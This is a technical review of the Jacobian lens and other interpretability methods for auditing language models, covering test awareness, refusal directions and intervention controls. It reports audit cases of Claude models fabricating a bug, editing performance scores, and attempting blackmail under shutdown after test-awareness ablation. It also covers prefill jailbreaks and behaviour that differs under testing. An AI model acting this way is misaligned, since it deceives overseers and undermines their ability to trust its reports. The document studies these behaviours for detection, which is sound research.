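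Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that signals its awareness of being tested with the symbol "§". They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about the X100, a fictional family of models that add "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed mentions of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The researchers built the J-lens on the original Qwen model, for which "§" had no such meaning, and applied it to the organism's hidden states before the symbol appeared.

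The lens scores used lists of evaluation words, deployment words and unrelated control words. Some scores were the total log-probability of one list. Others subtracted the control list, which removes any shift that raises all words together, or subtracted the deployment list from the evaluation list. The 22 resulting scores were compared with ten probes and with *activation oracles*, copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method at the token position just before the model begins to reason.

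| Prompts | J-lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens did best overall, but even its figures overstate how well it works. On BBH, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The J-lens figures also come from the best of 22 scores, chosen after the results were known, at the best of 11 positions. What the study calls the Anthropic readout had a median of only 0.531. Choosing the best result in this way can raise a score substantially. In the activation-oracle experiment, with the oracle's special training switched off, the median was 0.362 for the version in the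 table but 0.580 for the best of 18.

The AUROC of 0.717 could reflect errors in the symbol rather than the lens, if the organism sometimes recognises a test without marking it. Suppose it recognises every marked prompt as a test, and also a share $q$ of the unmarked ones. A perfect detector of recognition would then have an AUROC of $1 - q/2$ against the symbol, which equals 0.717 when the organism recognises 57% of the unmarked prompts as tests. Such a high share seems unlikely on WildChat, but conceivable on the sets designed to look like tests.

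The symbol also covers only one kind of awareness. The organism marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the organism was being tested. Across prompts, the symbol tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like an exam (correlation 0.42), but not where it had questioned the user's intentions (−0.09). The results are therefore better evidence about recognising exams than about recognising staged safety tests, the case that worries auditors most.

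### Whether training makes a secret easier to read

Nanda suspects that training a model organism often distorts its internals, for example by making it represent the planted topic all the time. "Reward" appearing in the lens output during a multiplication would fit this. If Nanda is right, a high hit rate on model organisms would overstate how well the lens works on a model that acquired an aim by accident.

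Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) provide evidence for this worry in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They examined seven versions of a small model, each trained by a different method to give false advice about baking cakes. They averaged the difference in hidden states between each version and the original model on unrelated web text, then decoded the result with Patchscopes. For the two versions trained on synthetic documents, 23% and 25% of the decoded tokens concerned the planted topic, compared with at most 0.13% for the other five. The training method therefore strongly affected how readable the topic was. Mixing unrelated data into the documents, a suggested remedy, did not help. The organism that cheats on code was also trained on synthetic documents in its first stage.

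Other results in the same study suggest the opposite, because crude training can damage a model and make its behaviour harder to read. Pando is a set of small Gemma models that each follow a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car. The released versions learned by imitating one-word answers, and their general chat quality fell to about 86% of the original model's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of them with preference pairs, which teach a model to favour one answer over another, and this largely restored the lost quality.

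They then tested how well an AI agent could work out each rule. The agent saw ten of the model's decisions, along with the logit lens's top 50 tokens at each layer, and wrote down a rule. A second agent used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. For one model, whose rule depends mainly on the car's brand, the second agent's accuracy rose from 0.56 before retraining to 0.76 after. Where the model had rejected a BMW, the average rank of "BMW" tokens in the readouts improved from 22.6 to 7.9. Before retraining, the first agent mentioned only price in four of five attempts, and after retraining it included the brand in four of five.

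The study chose this one case to illustrate the effect. The two accuracies also leave out the best and worst of the five attempts, and the averages over all five are 0.60 and 0.72. Accuracy can vary widely between attempts, and with a different interpretability tool it ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 over five attempts on a single unchanged model. Across all 80 models, after allowing for the depth of the rule, changes in general ability and naturalness accounted for a further 25% of the variation in how much recovery with the logit lens changed. This relationship between changes does not mean that retraining improved recovery on average.

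Among the released Pando models, rules were easier to recover with the logit lens when the model was more capable. They were also easier to recover for a baseline agent that saw only the ten decisions and had no access to the model's internals. This is because simple rules are easier to guess and also reduce the model's capability less when training installs them. Once the researchers controlled for the complexity of the rules, capability no longer predicted how easy they were to recover. Comparing each model before and after retraining avoids this problem, because the rule stays the same.

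The study's own organisms are 163 medical models with a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age. The more natural ones were not reliably easier or harder to read. For racial bias, models that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more bias-related words in the J-lens (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age bias, models that kept more of their chat quality showed fewer of these words (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49). A hit rate measured on one organism may therefore not apply even to another with the same behaviour.

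### Audits of released models

Anthropic has used the J-lens in pre-release alignment audits of Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues describe four cases from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, then planted one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values.

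In these cases the transcript supports the lens reading, because it records the fabricated bug and the altered scores. The lens adds evidence that the model represented what it was doing as fake, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But these cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. That would require counting how often "fake" and "panic" appear in lens readings from honest coding sessions, where a programmer might have good reasons to create fake data.

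The J-lens was more informative in an audit of Opus 4.5, where the transcript alone was puzzling. An auditing agent gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. The readout inside the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation when first reading the transcript, and calls the case strong support for using the lens to find hypotheses.

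A model can produce a disturbing readout without going on to behave badly. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Just before its reply, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs over six versions of the scenario. The words fit the situation, but treating them as a prediction of blackmail would have been a false alarm. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words from the hidden states to test their role.

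The same gap between readout and behaviour appeared when researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin an answer with an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The word "BUT" rose sharply in the J-lens, far more than in the model before its assistant training, yet in 88% of cases the model still went on to argue for that option.

A J-lens readout with no suspicious words does not rule out misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a sufficiently practised misbehaviour automatically, without using the representations that the lens can display. They propose the lens as a screening tool, so a suspicious word should prompt further investigation.

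### Giving the lens to an auditing agent

Reading thousands of word lists by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditing agent. They compared it with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a hidden state into learned features, and *natural-language autoencoders*, which describe a hidden state in sentences. According to Nanda's review, the J-lens did moderately better than the sparse autoencoders. It matched the natural-language autoencoders in some settings, and it is much easier to train and takes less compute to run.

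It did much worse at explaining why a model switched languages and at identifying reward hacking. Nanda doesn't know whether the agent, the lens or the labels caused this, but suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in one token, since "reward" has many meanings. By contrast, words such as "fake" and "trick" filled the readouts for the organism that cheats on code. This difference is a reason to doubt that success on that organism carries over to realistic cases.

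The comparison also lacks a known answer, which is the main advantage of a model organism. The labels for these cases depend partly on natural-language autoencoders, and neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Nanda is confident that they are always correct. If the autoencoder is wrong and the J-lens is right, the comparison would count the case as a miss for the J-lens.

The medical organisms do have known answers, and Wang, Bau and Wallace used them to check what a lens adds to questioning the model. Their auditing agent could send prompts, read the replies and ask for J-lens readouts. The readouts helped it find racial bias, but the benefit of such tools varied with the type of bias. Without any tool, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. If an audit reports only the agent's success with the lens, readers could therefore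 credit the lens with finding a bias that the model had openly mentioned.

### Suggesting an explanation and confirming it

Nanda considers the J-lens better at generating hypotheses than at validating them, so the review recommends running it early in an investigation. A tool that suggests ten explanations, nine of them wrong, can still save an auditor days of work if the tenth is right and can be checked another way. The same error rate would make the tool nearly useless for confirming a hypothesis.

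The J-lens and the natural-language autoencoders tended to agree in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements of test awareness. Nanda counts this as some corroboration, though both methods rely on the structure of the model's vocabulary and so may share errors, as may the logit lens and Patchscopes. If the J-lens showed test awareness during an evaluation but the model didn't mention it, Nanda would raise the probability of unspoken awareness by "a moderate amount".

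Nanda's replication illustrates the two steps. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" at the ends of lines of poetry. This suggested that the model was working out what kind of text it was reading. The team then checked other kinds of text and found the tokens on crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often in encyclopedia articles. This made the hypothesis more plausible but did not settle whether the tokens reflected that process or merely accompanied confusion.

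To test whether these tokens' directions played a causal role, the team pushed the hidden states away from them. The model then recognised puns and wordplay less often. For example, it answered a joke about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with a list of the egg's nutritional benefits. Reducing the component along these directions to zero, without pushing further, had little effect, and pushing at any single position had none. Nanda considers the result decent evidence of a causal role but acknowledges that steering may simply have disrupted the model.

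## Intervention experiments and the controls a causal claim needs

Researchers test whether a decoded word matters by changing the hidden state and running the later layers on the result. They can remove the word's direction, add it, or replace it with another, and these tests support different conclusions.

Ablation tests whether a direction in the hidden state is necessary for an answer. If removing the "spider" direction stops a model from answering "8" to a question about a spider's legs, the answer depended on something along that direction. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient. If adding the "spider" direction during a question about a dog's legs changes the answer to "8", the direction can produce that answer, though the model may never use it that way without intervention. An exchange test replaces part of the hidden state with the value it would have for another input,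 such as a question about an ant's legs, so the expected result is a specific new answer, "6". Getting that answer is stronger evidence than a successful ablation, because many kinds of damage could prevent the model from answering "8" but few would make it answer "6".

These tests target one named concept, unlike causal basis extraction, which ranks directions by their average effect. They can also reveal a leftover copy like the one in the second toy model, which decoding alone could not detect.

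### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $V$ be the matrix with these two columns. The product $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to the hidden state. The new state is

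$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. This is a much narrower change than replacing a whole hidden state, as Zhou and colleagues did for refusal. Gurnee and colleagues applied it at every token position across a range of layers, which gives later layers less chance to write "spider" back.

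On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacement concepts, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

The swap could also work if the direction for "spider" already included part of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" part of the direction for "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept should start to work at the same depth as swapping the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

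In the replication on Qwen described earlier, swapping the answer always had the stronger effect, and Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests also failed to replicate, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. The causal evidence for intermediate steps is therefore strong in Anthropic's models but patchy in Qwen.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because an experimenter can insert the same number at different steps. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A direction that only pushed the model towards a particular number would have had the same effect at both steps. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen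 outside the directions the J-lens reads.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether several tasks use the same representation of a concept. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to fit China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases and number-word swaps in none. Number swaps also failed in all 48 cases in the models that *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examines.

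Most failed swaps occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. A failed swap may therefore mean either that the model does not use the concept or that the lens has the wrong direction for it.

### Directions found without the lens

If the J-lens has the wrong direction for a concept, the error affects both the readout and any swap that uses that direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore constructed a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. Because the questions differ, the resulting direction for "China" should contain little information about any one answer.

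They split each direction into a J-lens part, which up to 25 J-lens directions could express, and a remainder. The J-lens part typically held 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. On 90 questions, swapping this part produced the expected answer 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when they *clamped* the J-lens part, holding it at its original value so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

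The lens therefore finds directions that the model relies on for these questions, but in the evidence-integration task described earlier, most of the effect came from the part of the state that the J-lens could not express.

Gurnee and colleagues ran another check on the arithmetic problem in Opus 4.5. They computed the average difference between hidden states for two values of an intermediate number and added it at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer when they did so at around layer 71, changing the 42 at around layer 79, and changing the final result only in the last few layers. The J-lens first shows each number at these depths. Nanda thinks this agreement rules out many ways in which the J-lens result could be spurious.

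### A word that matters in only some tasks

A model can represent a concept in several tasks and use it in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages with four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, the J-lens showed "Spanish" in all four. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers when it had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it. For example, when asked for a famous author, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

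The readouts did not show this difference, since the language's name appeared about equally often in every task. Similarly, a model might need the decoded concept "harm" to explain why a request is dangerous but not to refuse it.

### Removing signs of test awareness

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", at every position in the middle and late layers. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In the other runs, the model still declined, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that test awareness is one cause of the model's refusal to blackmail, but not the only one.

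Nanda suggests a simpler explanation, that removing a word's J-lens direction may only stop the model from writing that word. The model's later output depends on the reasoning it has already written, so leaving out a sentence about a test could change what it does next. Nanda expects that deleting the same words from the output vocabulary would also have reduced the 71% substantially.

Nanda still thinks there is probably some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of its 180 runs where it did not mention a test. After the ablation, the model did not mention a test in about 175 runs, and if all 13 blackmail attempts were among them, the rate was 7.4%. If blackmail depended only on whether the model mentioned a test, the chance of seeing none in the unmodified model's 52 runs would be about $0.926^{52} \approx 0.02$. This calculation treats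 the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts. Runs in which the model does not mention a test even without the ablation may also differ in other ways.

A direct control would block the 28 tokens from the output and leave the hidden states alone. If blackmail still rose as much, Nanda's explanation would be enough to account for the increase. The experiment is also weaker because the researchers chose the tokens from readouts on the same six prompts used for the test, and because they compared the ablated model with the unmodified model, not with one that had 28 unrelated directions removed.

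They used a better control in an experiment on honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupts it, and it became more honest even without interruptions. On transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25, so the ablation does not make every model less honest. On role-play scenarios with hidden deceptive instructions, a similar ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of that effect was not specific to the training.

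### When pushing works and removing does not

In the Qwen experiment on tokens meaning "what does this mean", steering away from the tokens impaired pun recognition, but ablating them had little effect. If pun recognition depended on the concept, ablating the tokens should have impaired it too.

One possible reason, which Nanda raises for J-lens interventions in general, is that the lens finds only an approximate direction. Suppose the concept lies along a unit vector $u$ with size $a$, and the lens gives a unit vector $v$ whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.5. Ablating $v$ subtracts $0.5a\,v$ from the state, which leaves

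$$a - 0.5 \times 0.5a = 0.75a$$

of the concept in place. Removing all of it requires subtracting $2a\,v$, four times as much. That also moves the state by about $1.7a$ at right angles to $u$, which is a larger change than the concept itself.

Strong steering may therefore succeed because it removes the concept, or because the unrelated change damages the model. Nanda's team tried to limit damage by using the largest strength at which replies stayed coherent, and scored only replies that were coherent and on topic. This excludes obvious breakdowns, but a model that had lost the ability to detect double meanings for any reason would still write a coherent reply about the nutritional value of eggs. Testing other difficult skills at the same strength would help separate the two explanations.

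### Correcting false answers in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested how the Italian–English model Minerva-7B handles questions that contain a falsehood, such as one about the population of "London, capital of France". They crossed 25 facts with five ways of presenting a falsehood, for 125 prompts in total. The model answered 29 incorrectly, and on 25 of those the J-lens still ranked the true name in its top ten. Davide and Collovà then erased different directions from the later layers on these 25 prompts.

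| Direction erased | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |

Erasing the false name also made three answers worse. The study's automatic check did not detect this harm because it only tested whether the new answer contained the true name. It could count an answer as corrected if it had already been right, if it named the right thing but was still false, or if it had become worse. Davide and Collovà therefore had two people rate the outputs for the false-name and random directions without knowing which was which. For the false-name direction, the raters agreed in 84% of cases on whether an answer was corrected, but in only 68% on its rating on a five-level scale. A language model used as a rater in an earlier round never applied the label "degraded". Both rounds gave the same result,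 11 corrections against none, but 18 of the 25 prompts presented the falsehood in the same way, so the result mainly concerns that one kind of error.

The random control is weaker than it looks because ablation removes only the part of the hidden state that lies along the chosen direction, and for a random direction that part is usually small. Minerva's states have 4,096 coordinates, so the part is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of the state's length. It can be much larger for a concept's direction. Davide and Collovà matched the lengths of the vectors, but this does not make the changes to the state equal in size. The control with the true name is more convincing because it changed 12 outputs and corrected none.

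Nanda's objection about words applies here too. On 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, erasing the true name's direction removed the name from 99 answers. One answer then described the painter of the Mona Lisa as "an Italian artist named Italian painter", which kept related information but not the name. Erasing a false name's direction may likewise only block that name, so that the model outputs its next candidate instead.

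The choice of lens made little difference in the Minerva ablation. By the automatic check, the true name returned in 13 cases with the J-lens direction and 12 with the logit-lens direction. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens and tuned lens as of little use for interventions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating J-lens directions on two-step questions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The difference may have been small in the Minerva ablation because it covered layers 19 to 29 of 32, and the J-lens and logit lens become more alike closer to the output.

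Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It was 77% accurate at layer 10, but erasing its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that information can be decodable without controlling what the model writes. However, they erased the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was about 61% accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence about the role of the information at layer 10.

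### Recognising harm and refusing

The standard causal experiment on refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed one direction from differences in average hidden states. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. They therefore describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

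Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals caused by missing information or lack of ability. Steering along any of the directions had much the same effect, but several refusal components remained after ablation. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found infinite families of directions that can each control refusal. A direction that passes tests of necessity and sufficiency may therefore be only one of many that would.

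The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, also separate refusal from recognizing harm. *Minionese* reports that they took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. They also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

*J-Anchor* (2026) uses this separation to defend against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Such attacks can suppress a refusal without fully erasing the internal safety signal. The defence builds separate sets of J-lens directions for harmfulness and refusal, and restores the refusal component when it is too weak.

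A decoded "harm" can thus be accurate without being part of what produces a refusal. The word may reflect the topic of the request, or a real judgement that the model uses only to answer questions about danger. It may also be a word from the refusal the model is about to write, in which case the decision to refuse came first.

### How an intervention can mislead

An ablation can miss a real cause if the model has a backup, as in the earlier toy model, where either of two coordinates could produce a refusal. The refusal components that survive ablation may be a real example. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) ablates one layer at a time and then a block of neighbouring layers together. If only the joint ablation has an effect, the layers probably hold copies of the same information.

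An intervention can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) tests models on sound recordings and, in one setting, subtracts the "dog" component twice, which reverses it. A recording without a dog would more naturally produce little or none of that component than a large negative amount. The model's response to the reversed state may therefore reveal nothing about how it uses the concept.

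Patching can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates:

- $c$ carries the real recognition of harm and equals 1 for harmful requests.
- $a$ is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it.
- $b$ is 0 on every normal prompt, but a later layer would respond if it changed.

Let the final score for "refuse" be $3c + 6b$ and the score for "comply" be 0. The model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95.

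An experimenter patches only the direction that combines $a$ and $b$ equally, replacing its value with the one from a harmless request. This changes $a$ from 1 to 0 and $b$ from 0 to −1. The score for "refuse" falls from 3 to −3, and the probability of refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The patched direction seems to carry the recognition of harm, but in normal use $a$ has no effect and $b$ never changes. Patching both coordinates would give $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, and the probability would stay at 0.95. An effect that disappears when the experimenter patches more of the state is a sign of this problem.

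A model may stop refusing because an intervention has damaged it generally, and this is the easiest explanation to overlook. Gurnee and colleagues checked for general damage after removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position. The heaviest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification, which suggests that the effect was selective.

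*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) repeats the ablation as a control in a model whose direction had already failed validation. A change in that model's behaviour would suggest that the ablation causes a general disturbance. The paper also generates the normal and ablated replies with the same code, so that software differences cannot be mistaken for an effect of the ablation.

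### Testing a claim about harm at layer 12

Suppose a study decodes "dangerous" from layer 12 of a chat model and claims that recognition of harm at that layer causes refusal. To test this, the experimenter should remove the layer-12 harm component and measure both how often the model refuses and whether it judges each request harmful when asked separately. The removal would affect these two measures differently under different explanations.

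| Explanation | Refusals | Answers to "Is this request harmful?" | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm causes refusal | Fall | Change to "no" | Unchanged |
| The direction belongs to refusal itself | Fall | Stay "yes" | Unchanged |
| The model recognises harm but refuses for another reason | Unchanged | Change to "no" | Unchanged |
| The ablation only blocks certain words | Use other words | Stay "yes" | Unchanged |
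| The ablation damages the model | Fall | Become erratic | Get worse |

Only the first row supports the claim. The experimenter can score whether a reply begins with a refusal, so the model never has to write a harmful answer. The protocol has eight steps:

1. Fix the words, the layer and the definition of a refusal on one set of prompts before looking at the test set. The test set pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and topic. The claim fails as stated if the chosen words rank as high at layer 12 for the harmless requests.

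2. Find the harm direction by a second method that does not use the vocabulary, such as the average difference between the paired requests. If this direction already separates new pairs at layer 5, and changing it there alters the model's judgement, then recognition does not begin at layer 12. If it separates nothing at layer 12, the decoded words may come from the lens.

3. Ablate both versions of the direction, clamping them in later layers so that the model cannot rebuild the concept. Then patch the harm component from each harmful request into its harmless partner. The claim fails if refusals of harmful requests don't fall, unless there is evidence of a backup. It also loses its support if the patched harmless requests become "harmful" in the model's judgement but the model still answers them.

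4. Repeat the ablation with random directions and with directions for unrelated concepts, scaled to change the hidden state by the same amount. If the harm direction were no different from $n$ random ones, it would have the largest effect with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19. If the random directions reduce refusals as much, the ablation result is no evidence for the claim.

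5. Vary the strength and plot a dose-response curve. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, provide a model for this. They increased J-lens steering in steps of 1% of the hidden state's length, up to 50%, until the answer changed. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of trivia questions, correct answers changed at 15% on average and wrong ones at 5%. Weakly held answers therefore change easily, and borderline refusals may do the same whatever the direction. The result counts against the claim if refusals change only at strengths beyond the range found in normal prompts, or if random directions give the same curve.

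6. Test unrelated tasks at the same strength, along with refusals that have nothing to do with harm, such as those for missing information. If these change as much as safety refusals do, the intervention has not isolated the recognition of harm.

7. Repeat everything on held-out requests with new topics, phrasings and types of attack. The uncertainty should come from resampling requests, because several replies to the same request are not independent. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* resamples its questions for this reason. If the effect disappears, the claim is wrong for anything beyond the original prompts.

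8. Repeat the test in a second model, with a rule for choosing the corresponding layer that the experimenter sets in advance. A failure there would refute a claim about chat models in general, though the result for the first model could still be correct.

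## Reviews of published claims and tests against null models

Running every step of an intervention protocol takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which claims need one and which readouts an easier test could already have ruled out. Two position papers on interpretability are relevant here, though neither is mainly about lenses. Joshi and colleagues compare the wording of published claims with the evidence behind them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which a method finds a plausible explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

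### Pearl's ladder

Each rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation is a type of question that needs its own type of evidence. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $y$ be whether the model refuses.

- **Association:** does knowing $h$ help to predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$?
- **Intervention:** does the refusal rate change when an experimenter sets the state to $\tilde h$ and lets the later layers run? This compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$.
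- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt $x_0$, where a jailbreak succeeded, would the model have refused if its state had been $\tilde h$?

A lens readout is evidence about association, the lowest rung of the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims, at the top of the ladder, largely unverifiable because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed. Part of this is easier with a language model than with a patient, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed, but choosing the edit is still difficult. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the harm?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which change to the hidden state counts as recognising harm, and a decoded word isn't enough to identify that change.

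Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. In a *rung mismatch*, the evidence is on a lower rung than the claim, as when researchers decode "sorry" from a layer and conclude that the layer causes the refusal. In an *identification gap*, the evidence is on the right rung but fits several explanations equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of how an identification gap arises and how to close it. Adapted to refusal, the example is a model that records harm in two places, A and B, and refuses if either equals 1. A researcher keeps A, sets B to zero, and finds that the model still behaves normally, so A looks like the whole mechanism. But the test gives the same result if the researcher keeps B and sets A to zero. Setting A or B to 1 on a harmless request distinguishes the explanations.

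| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Harmless, A set to 1 | Harmless, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Prediction if only A matters | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| Prediction if only B matters | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| Prediction if both matter | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |

Preferring the simplest explanation would not help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. The researcher in this example also knows which interventions to try, whereas finding them in a large network is an open problem. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team reverse-engineered the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that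 both were incomplete.

### Claim language in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to estimate how often the wording of interpretability papers implies more than the method can establish. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted each claim and scored the rungs of its method and its wording separately from 1 to 3. "Predicts" and "is decodable" count as rung 1, "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as rung 3. A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method.

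Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Most gaps were one rung, typically an activation-patching result described as "the circuit". The other 23 were two rungs, the largest possible gap, which occurs only when a rung-3 claim is based on an observational method. Only 36 claims were based on observational methods, so nearly two-thirds of them had a two-rung gap.

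That figure is the most relevant to decoding, but it depends heavily on how the study codes a few verbs. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, while the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist, a probing study reporting that a model "encodes" harm has no gap. The codebook also doesn't list the logit lens, although its entries for probing and for recording activations suggest rung 1.

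The overall rate is also uncertain. It fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording. They call 47% to 54% the robust range, but seven language models that scored the same claims separately gave rates from 34.4% to 65.6%. The models' agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, which is below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.6. The scoring also ignores hedges, so "may encode" scores the same as "encodes". The study supports the conclusion that readers can often take more from a paper than its method shows, but Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the findings themselves to be wrong.

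### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The salmon in the other paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

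*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gathers similar results from neural networks with random weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of important input features and some causal methods have all produced plausible explanations for such networks. The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

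$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(q(M), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(M)$ is the model's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference.

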